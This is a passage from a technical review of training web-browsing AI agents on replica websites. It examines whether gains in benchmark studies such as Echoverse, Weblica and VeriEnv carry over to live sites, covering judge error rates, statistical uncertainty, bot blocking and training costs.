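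Nobody has yet shown how much training on such faults would help. The studies that injected them tested existing agents and didn't train new ones on the disturbed sites. Their results show that existing agents lack certain skills, which agents can't practice on a clean replica. But training on scripted faults might only teach an agent to handle those particular faults.

### How close the copy has to be

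A rough copy may be good enough early in training, when an agent still has to learn to search, fill in forms and stop when it has finished. One of TimeWarp's results supports this. Llama-3.1 8B could barely operate the sites at first and scored 0.8% on version 5, the modern design. After training only on version 1, which looks decades older, it scored 7.1% on version 5. Some of that gain may come from learning to write its actions in the right format, but a crude site can teach that too. The same training lowered Qwen-3 4B's score from 18.8% to 9.7%.

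The opposing view is that developers underestimate the remaining differences between a good copy and a large public site. Each difference may be rare, but a long task gives the agent many chances to encounter one. If 1% of steps involve something the agent never learned to handle, and each such surprise ends the attempt, a 30-step task will fail about 26% of the time for this reason alone. A replica without those surprises would show none of these failures.

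The two views are compatible if a replica's value depends on how much the agent can already do. A developer can watch for the point where training on the replica stops helping by keeping one of its designs out of training and testing the agent on it regularly. If the score on the training designs keeps rising while the score on the unseen one falls, the agent has started to learn details specific to the training designs instead of the task.

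## Testing whether the skills carry over to live sites

An agent can do well on a replica design it has never seen and still fail on the public web. Developers want transfer, which is improvement on sites that played no part in training. Most teams measure it with two benchmarks of live sites: WebVoyager, which has 643 tasks on 15 well-known sites, and Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 sites. The tasks in both mainly involve finding information. *Weblica* warns that search shortcuts can solve up to 51% of the WebVoyager tasks, so an agent may score well there without learning to operate the sites.

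### Setting up a fair comparison

The test should run the same agent before and after training and change nothing else. Several things can raise a live score even if the agent learned nothing about websites from the replicas:

- **Overlap.** If the training set includes a copy of a test site, the score shows how well the copy works, not whether the agent can handle unfamiliar sites.
- **Action format.** An untrained model may fail because it writes its clicks in the wrong form. Pandya and colleagues avoid this in Echoverse by giving the base agent just enough synthetic rollouts to learn the format before they measure its starting score.
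- **Browser.** Some browser services get past the blocks that sites put on automated traffic.
- **Number of attempts.** The *Weblica* agent solves 39.2% of Online-Mind2Web in one attempt per task, and 68.8% if any of eight attempts may count. Choosing among attempts also helps. In CLIFT, Zhang and colleagues raised GPT-5.5's score from 49.7% to 61.0% this way without training it.
- **Date.** Live sites change, so both versions of the agent should attempt each task at about the same time.

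Scores also vary by chance. Let n be the number of tasks, b the number that only the trained agent solves and c the number that only the untrained agent solves. Then:

gain = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose the trained agent solves nine more of 300 tasks, a gain of 3 percentage points. If it gained nine tasks and lost none, the standard error is about 1 point and the gain is convincing. If it gained 40 and lost 31, the standard error is 2.8 points and the gain could easily be luck. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a paper reports only the two totals. Repeated runs also help, and *Weblica* ran each experiment three times.

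People should then review some of the verdicts, especially on tasks where the two agents got different ones, because those tasks account for the whole measured gain. They should also review a sample of the other tasks, since a judge may have accepted both attempts when only one was right.

### Live scores depend on model judges

Replicas let a developer train an agent without relying on model judges, but both benchmarks use a model to decide whether the agent succeeded. The evidence that database checks produce better agents therefore depends on the kind of judgment those checks were meant to replace.

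Pandya and colleagues call this noise tolerable for a leaderboard, though not for a training reward. Whether they are right depends on what kind of error the judge makes. If the agent's true success rate is p, and the judge accepts a share t of successes and f of failures, then:

judged score = pt + (1 − p)f

A judge's errors can hide part of the gain from training. If the judge passes a share t of successful runs and a share f of failed ones, and training changes neither rate, the judged gain is the true gain multiplied by (t − f). Rosset and colleagues measured t = 0.67 and f = 0.22 for WebJudge, Online-Mind2Web's judge. At those rates, a true gain of 10 points would appear as only 4.5.

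The opposite happens if training makes the agent's failures more convincing. If the agent truly solves 40% of tasks both before and after training, but f rises from 0.22 to 0.27, the judged score still rises by 0.6 × 0.05, or 3 points. Imitation could have this effect, because an agent that copies a stronger model's rollouts also copies how that model reports its results.

The risk is greater when a judge also supplied the training reward. The *Weblica* agent trained on GPT-4o's verdicts, and the live benchmarks then scored it with their own judges. Testing with a different judge is sensible, but two language models may mistake the same kinds of failure for success. The Echoverse agent tested on live sites had learned to imitate only rollouts that passed a check against the database, so no screenshot judge had shaped its behaviour.

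### Echoverse on live sites

Pandya and colleagues trained their 9B agent by imitation on ten generated apps and two sets of small sites, using no data from live sites. They then ran each benchmark through a hosted browser service, which gets past many bot blocks, and again from an ordinary datacentre connection.

| Benchmark | Browser | Before | After | Gain in points | Gain in tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
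| WebVoyager | Hosted | 66.5% | 71.5% | 5.0 | About 32 of 643 |
| WebVoyager | Datacentre | 50.9% | 55.6% | 4.7 | About 30 of 643 |
| Online-Mind2Web | Hosted | 40.5% | 43.4% | 2.9 | About 9 of 300 |
| Online-Mind2Web | Datacentre | 29.5% | 37.2% | 7.7 | About 23 of 300 |

The last column assumes that each evaluation used every task in the benchmark. If the scores before and after came from separate samples of that size, the 95% interval for the hosted gain would run from about 0 to 10 points on WebVoyager and from −5 to 11 on Online-Mind2Web. Using the same tasks both times should narrow these intervals. All four scores rose, which is somewhat reassuring, but they aren't independent because the same two agents attempted the same two sets of tasks.

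Bot blocking affected the scores more than training did. Switching the untrained agent to the hosted browser added 15.6 points on WebVoyager and 11.0 on Online-Mind2Web. These gains were three to four times as large as the gains from training measured in the hosted browser. On both benchmarks, the untrained agent in the hosted browser beat the trained agent in the datacentre. A developer who measured WebVoyager in the datacentre before training and in the hosted browser afterwards would report a rise from 50.9% to 71.5%, but only about five of those 20.6 points would come from training.

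The live gains are also small compared with the gains on the replicas, where the average score over fourteen sets of test tasks rose from 36.5% to 67.1%. Pandya and colleagues attribute this to coverage, since their apps mostly teach the agent to change data behind a login, while the benchmark tasks mostly involve looking things up on public sites.

To support this explanation, they added their replica of a code-hosting site to an earlier, smaller training mix, and the score on the live GitHub tasks rose from 58.5% to 63.4%. Those percentages match 24 and 26 out of 41 tasks, so the improvement is probably two tasks. Overall scores rose by 2.0 points on WebVoyager and 1.6 on Online-Mind2Web.

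In a more informative experiment, they trained the agent only on small sites built around date pickers and search filters. Its Online-Mind2Web score rose from 29.5% to 34.3%, a gain of about 14 tasks. Training on the full set of ten apps gained about 23 tasks from the same starting score. Much of what carried over may therefore be skill with controls that public sites share, rather than knowledge of whole workflows.

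If the coverage explanation is right, the benchmarks don't measure the main purpose of these replicas. They can't show whether practising tasks like booking and sending on a replica makes an agent better at them on a live site. A developer could test this on a small scale with their own accounts, where the site's terms allow it. For example, the agent could send a message from one test account to another on the live site, and a program could check whether the right message arrived, without a model judge.

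Pandya and colleagues report scores on live sites only for the agent trained by imitation. For the agent they later trained with reinforcement learning, they report scores only on held-out tasks in the replicas.

### Whether shallow replicas do harm

To measure how much a replica's depth matters, Pandya and colleagues took two WebVoyager sites, Allrecipes and Hugging Face, and trained one copy of the base agent on shallow replicas built for them and another on deep ones. They then tested all three agents on the live sites:

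| Live site | No replica training | Shallow replicas | Deep replicas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allrecipes | 80% | 75% | 85% |
| Hugging Face | 48% | 48% | 65% |

In their introduction, Pandya and colleagues present this result as showing that training on shallow sites is worse than no training. Later they say more cautiously that it can be worse, and that two sites with a few dozen tasks each aren't enough to show how much depth helps.

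Even the cautious version has little evidence behind it. The paper doesn't report the number of Allrecipes tasks, but if it was 40, the three scores are 32, 30 and 34 tasks, and the harm amounts to two tasks. If the scores came from separate samples of 40 tasks, the 95% interval for the change would run from −23 to +13 percentage points. On Hugging Face, shallow training made no difference.

The benefit of deep training on Hugging Face is somewhat better supported. The agent completed about six more of the 37 tasks and ran out of steps on 9 instead of 15, which fits the claim that it got stuck in loops less often. The interval for the gain is still wide, from about −6 to +39 points.

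The experiment also changed site depth and task type together. The shallow sites had short, self-contained tasks, while the deep sites had tasks whose later steps depend on earlier ones. Longer tasks might have produced the same gain on a simpler site. Training a third copy of the model on short tasks in the deep replicas would help separate the two effects. The two training sets were similar in size, but Pandya and colleagues didn't match them rollout for rollout.

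A poor replica could still plausibly do harm, since training on TimeWarp's oldest site design roughly halved one small model's score on the modern design. But that model trained on a single outdated design, which is a different problem from training on a shallow replica.

### Results from other replicas

Chae and colleagues trained two small models on the VeriEnv replicas and tested them on WebArena-Lite, which has 165 tasks on self-hosted sites, and on Online-Mind2Web, which uses live sites. They removed the live tasks whose sites blocked the agent and scored the remaining 220 with a 7B version of WebJudge.

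| Model | Benchmark | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | WebArena-Lite | 7.88% (13 tasks) | 13.94% (23 tasks) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | WebArena-Lite | 3.03% (5 tasks) | 12.73% (21 tasks) |
| Qwen3-4B | Online-Mind2Web | 13.18% (29 tasks) | 20.45% (45 tasks) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Online-Mind2Web | 11.36% (25 tasks) | 24.55% (54 tasks) |

These gains are larger than most of Echoverse's, and Llama's score on the live sites more than doubled. But both models started very low, and part of the improvement may come from formatting actions better. Chae and colleagues credit the WebArena-Lite gains partly to more stable reasoning and action writing. They also trained both models on ADP, a collection of existing web-agent data. This brought Llama to 24.09% on Online-Mind2Web, one task behind VeriEnv, but lowered Qwen's score to 11.36%. They attribute Llama's result to overlap between ADP's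 data and the benchmark, and Qwen's to ADP's mixed formats. If mixed formats did lower Qwen's score, then well-formatted data can probably raise a score even if the model learns nothing new about websites.

It is also hard to confirm that the live sites were unfamiliar to the agent. Chae and colleagues say they excluded any site that appears in the benchmarks' test tasks, but they don't say when. They also say that 97 training sites remained from 136 candidates after 39 failed to build, which doesn't show where the exclusion took place. A published list of the training sites would settle this.

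*Weblica* reports the most consistent live gains. Its 8B agent's average score on three live benchmarks rose from 24.8% to 35.6%, and its score on unseen generated sites rose from 56.9% to 70.6%. Most of the gain on generated sites therefore also appeared on live ones, unlike in Echoverse. This may be because half of the reinforcement learning tasks used recordings of real sites, and because the agent had first imitated 51,700 rollouts, apparently from live sites. The result supports the recipe as a whole, but it doesn't show how much training on generated sites alone would help.

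*Weblica* chose which skills its generated sites should teach by studying another agent's attempts at the Online-Mind2Web tasks, which could have given the trained agent an advantage on that benchmark. But the agent gained 10.6 points there, about the same as on the other two benchmarks, DeepShop (10.1) and WebTailBench (11.7), so there is little sign of such an advantage.

*InfiniteWeb* (2026) also trained an agent with reinforcement learning on generated sites and used code to award partial credit. The agent's Online-Mind2Web score rose from 23.0% to 28.7%. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop programs, its score rose from 24.5% to 31.4%. Since the desktop gain was at least as large as the web gain, the agent may have learned general skills, such as clicking more accurately or planning over more steps.

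### More rollouts or more sites

A developer with money left over can collect more rollouts on existing replicas or build new ones, and Pandya and colleagues tested both options using the datacentre browser. When they increased the rollouts from 6,400 to about 20,000 on the same sites, the score on the replicas kept rising, but live performance appeared to level off. WebVoyager went from 54.8% to 55.6% and Online-Mind2Web fell from 40.1% to 37.2%, and both changes are small enough to be chance.

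Adding sites helped for longer, and the WebVoyager score was highest when the agent trained on the full set. Pandya and colleagues conclude that an agent can learn only a limited amount of transferable skill from each site, and that further practice there mostly improves what it can already do on that site. They make this claim for WebVoyager and the replicas, and don't say what happened on Online-Mind2Web. They also don't say whether they kept the total number of rollouts the same as they added sites. If it grew, some of the gain could come from the extra data, although their first experiment suggests that extra data alone does little.

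In VeriEnv, scores on both WebArena and Online-Mind2Web generally rose as Chae and colleagues increased the number of training sites.

AutoWebWorld, which generates sites from finite state machines, seems to contradict Echoverse. Wu and colleagues found that live scores kept rising as they added data from the same 29 sites:

| Training samples | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 3.92% | 1.22% |
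| 256 | 17.59% | 7.32% |
| 1,024 | 19.09% | 7.93% |
| 16,253 | 27.42% | 14.02% |

But a sample here is a single step or an exercise in locating an element, not a whole rollout. The largest set came from 1,215 distinct rollouts, or about 42 per site. Echoverse's gains levelled off above 6,400 rollouts on twelve sets of sites, or more than 500 per set. Both results fit a curve that rises and then flattens.

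The AutoWebWorld scores also depend heavily on the test conditions. Wu and colleagues used only the nine most stable WebVoyager sites, allowed 15 actions per task and had Gemini 3 Flash judge the results. Under these conditions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 5.46%, about the same as the untrained 7B model's 5.62%. Gemini 3 Pro is a much stronger model, which suggests that the test measured both how well a model uses websites and how well it fits the setup.

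In CUA-Gym, Wang and colleagues separated the effect of adding apps from the effect of adding rollouts more carefully, though they tested on desktop tasks from OSWorld. They trained one agent on 3,000 rollouts from 10 apps, a second on 3,000 from 80 apps and a third on 6,000 from 80 apps. Going from 10 apps to 80 without adding rollouts helped modestly, and doubling the rollouts from the 80 apps helped substantially more. Wang and colleagues say that more rollouts can't make up for a lack of variety, but they didn't train an agent on 6,000 rollouts from 10 apps, which would test this.

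When a developer has few rollouts per site, collecting more is probably worthwhile. Once there are hundreds per site, adding another replica site seems more useful. The developer can estimate when to switch by training on half of the rollouts, then on all of them, and comparing the scores on live sites.

### Transfer to another hosted site

Wang and colleagues tested their main agents on WebArena, whose self-hosted sites differ from the 94 mock apps in the training set. The smaller agent's score rose from 40.8% to 44.5%, a gain of about 30 of the 812 tasks. The larger agent's score rose from 54.0% to 56.0%, a gain of about 16 tasks. The largest training runs used a single random seed, so the two-point gain in particular could be due to chance. On the desktop tasks in OSWorld, the same agents gained 7.6 and 10.4 points.

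The WebArena gains show that the agents can apply some of what they learned to software they hadn't seen. The gains are weaker evidence about the live web because on a hosted test site, as on a training replica, the data stays fixed, pages load quickly from a nearby server, and nobody blocks the agent or redesigns the site. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their mock apps leave out login procedures, network delays and rate limits. WebArena has logins, but it can't show whether an agent trained without delays and rate limits can handle them. The training also included 16 desktop programs, which may account for part of the gain.

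A clear advantage of hosted tests is that programs can check the results. WebArena's checks are sometimes wrong, but people can find and correct the errors by inspecting the stored data. Hosted and live tests therefore have different weaknesses, and a gain on both is more convincing than a larger gain on only one. VeriEnv's two models improved on both. The Echoverse agent improved on live sites and on its own replicas, but Pandya and colleagues report no score on anyone else's hosted sites.

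### Replicas against live sites at equal cost

None of these projects compared two copies of an agent trained on the same budget, one on replicas and the other on live sites, though two results come close to that comparison.

In VeriEnv, Chae and colleagues treated WebArena's sites as stand-ins for real services and trained their agents only on replicas of those sites. They compared their method with PAE, an earlier method in which one model generates tasks and another judges the rollouts. Over several rounds of training on three kinds of site, VeriEnv's agents improved more, and more steadily, than PAE's. In one PAE failure they describe, the judge accepted a rollout because its answer contained information that looked relevant, although the agent had never reached the intended recipe page.

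This supports checkable tasks, but VeriEnv and PAE differ in how they write tasks as well as how they score them. Scoring VeriEnv's own tasks with PAE's judge would isolate the effect of the reward. Chae and colleagues also don't say that the two methods had equal budgets. The target was a fixed, self-hosted site, so the result is weak evidence about performance on unfamiliar live sites.

The second comparison is between two Microsoft agents built on the same 9B Qwen3.5 model. Pandya and colleagues trained theirs only on synthetic sites, and it scored 71.5% on WebVoyager and 43.4% on Online-Mind2Web. Awadallah and colleagues trained Fara-1.5 on both live sites and replicas, and it scored 86.6% and 63.4%. The lead of 15 to 20 points suggests that live data helps a great deal on benchmarks of public sites, though the two training sets also differ in many other ways. Pandya and colleagues caution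 that their models aren't comparable with the Fara ones.

Wu and colleagues put the cost of a demonstration in AutoWebWorld at $0.04, compared with $1 for one from Microsoft's earlier live-site pipeline. They divided about $447 by all 11,663 demonstrations, but many of these were near-duplicates, and they kept only 1,215 for training. Each demonstration they kept therefore cost about $0.37, so the replica is still cheaper, but by a factor of about three instead of 25.

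A proper experiment would give each copy of the agent the same total budget, including the cost of building sites, writing checks and running judges. It would test both copies on unfamiliar live sites, with people reviewing the verdicts, and on tasks that change data in test accounts. It should also repeat the comparison with more than one budget, because most of a replica's cost comes before the first rollout. Live training may therefore do better on a small budget, and gains on live sites from replica training may level off on a large one.
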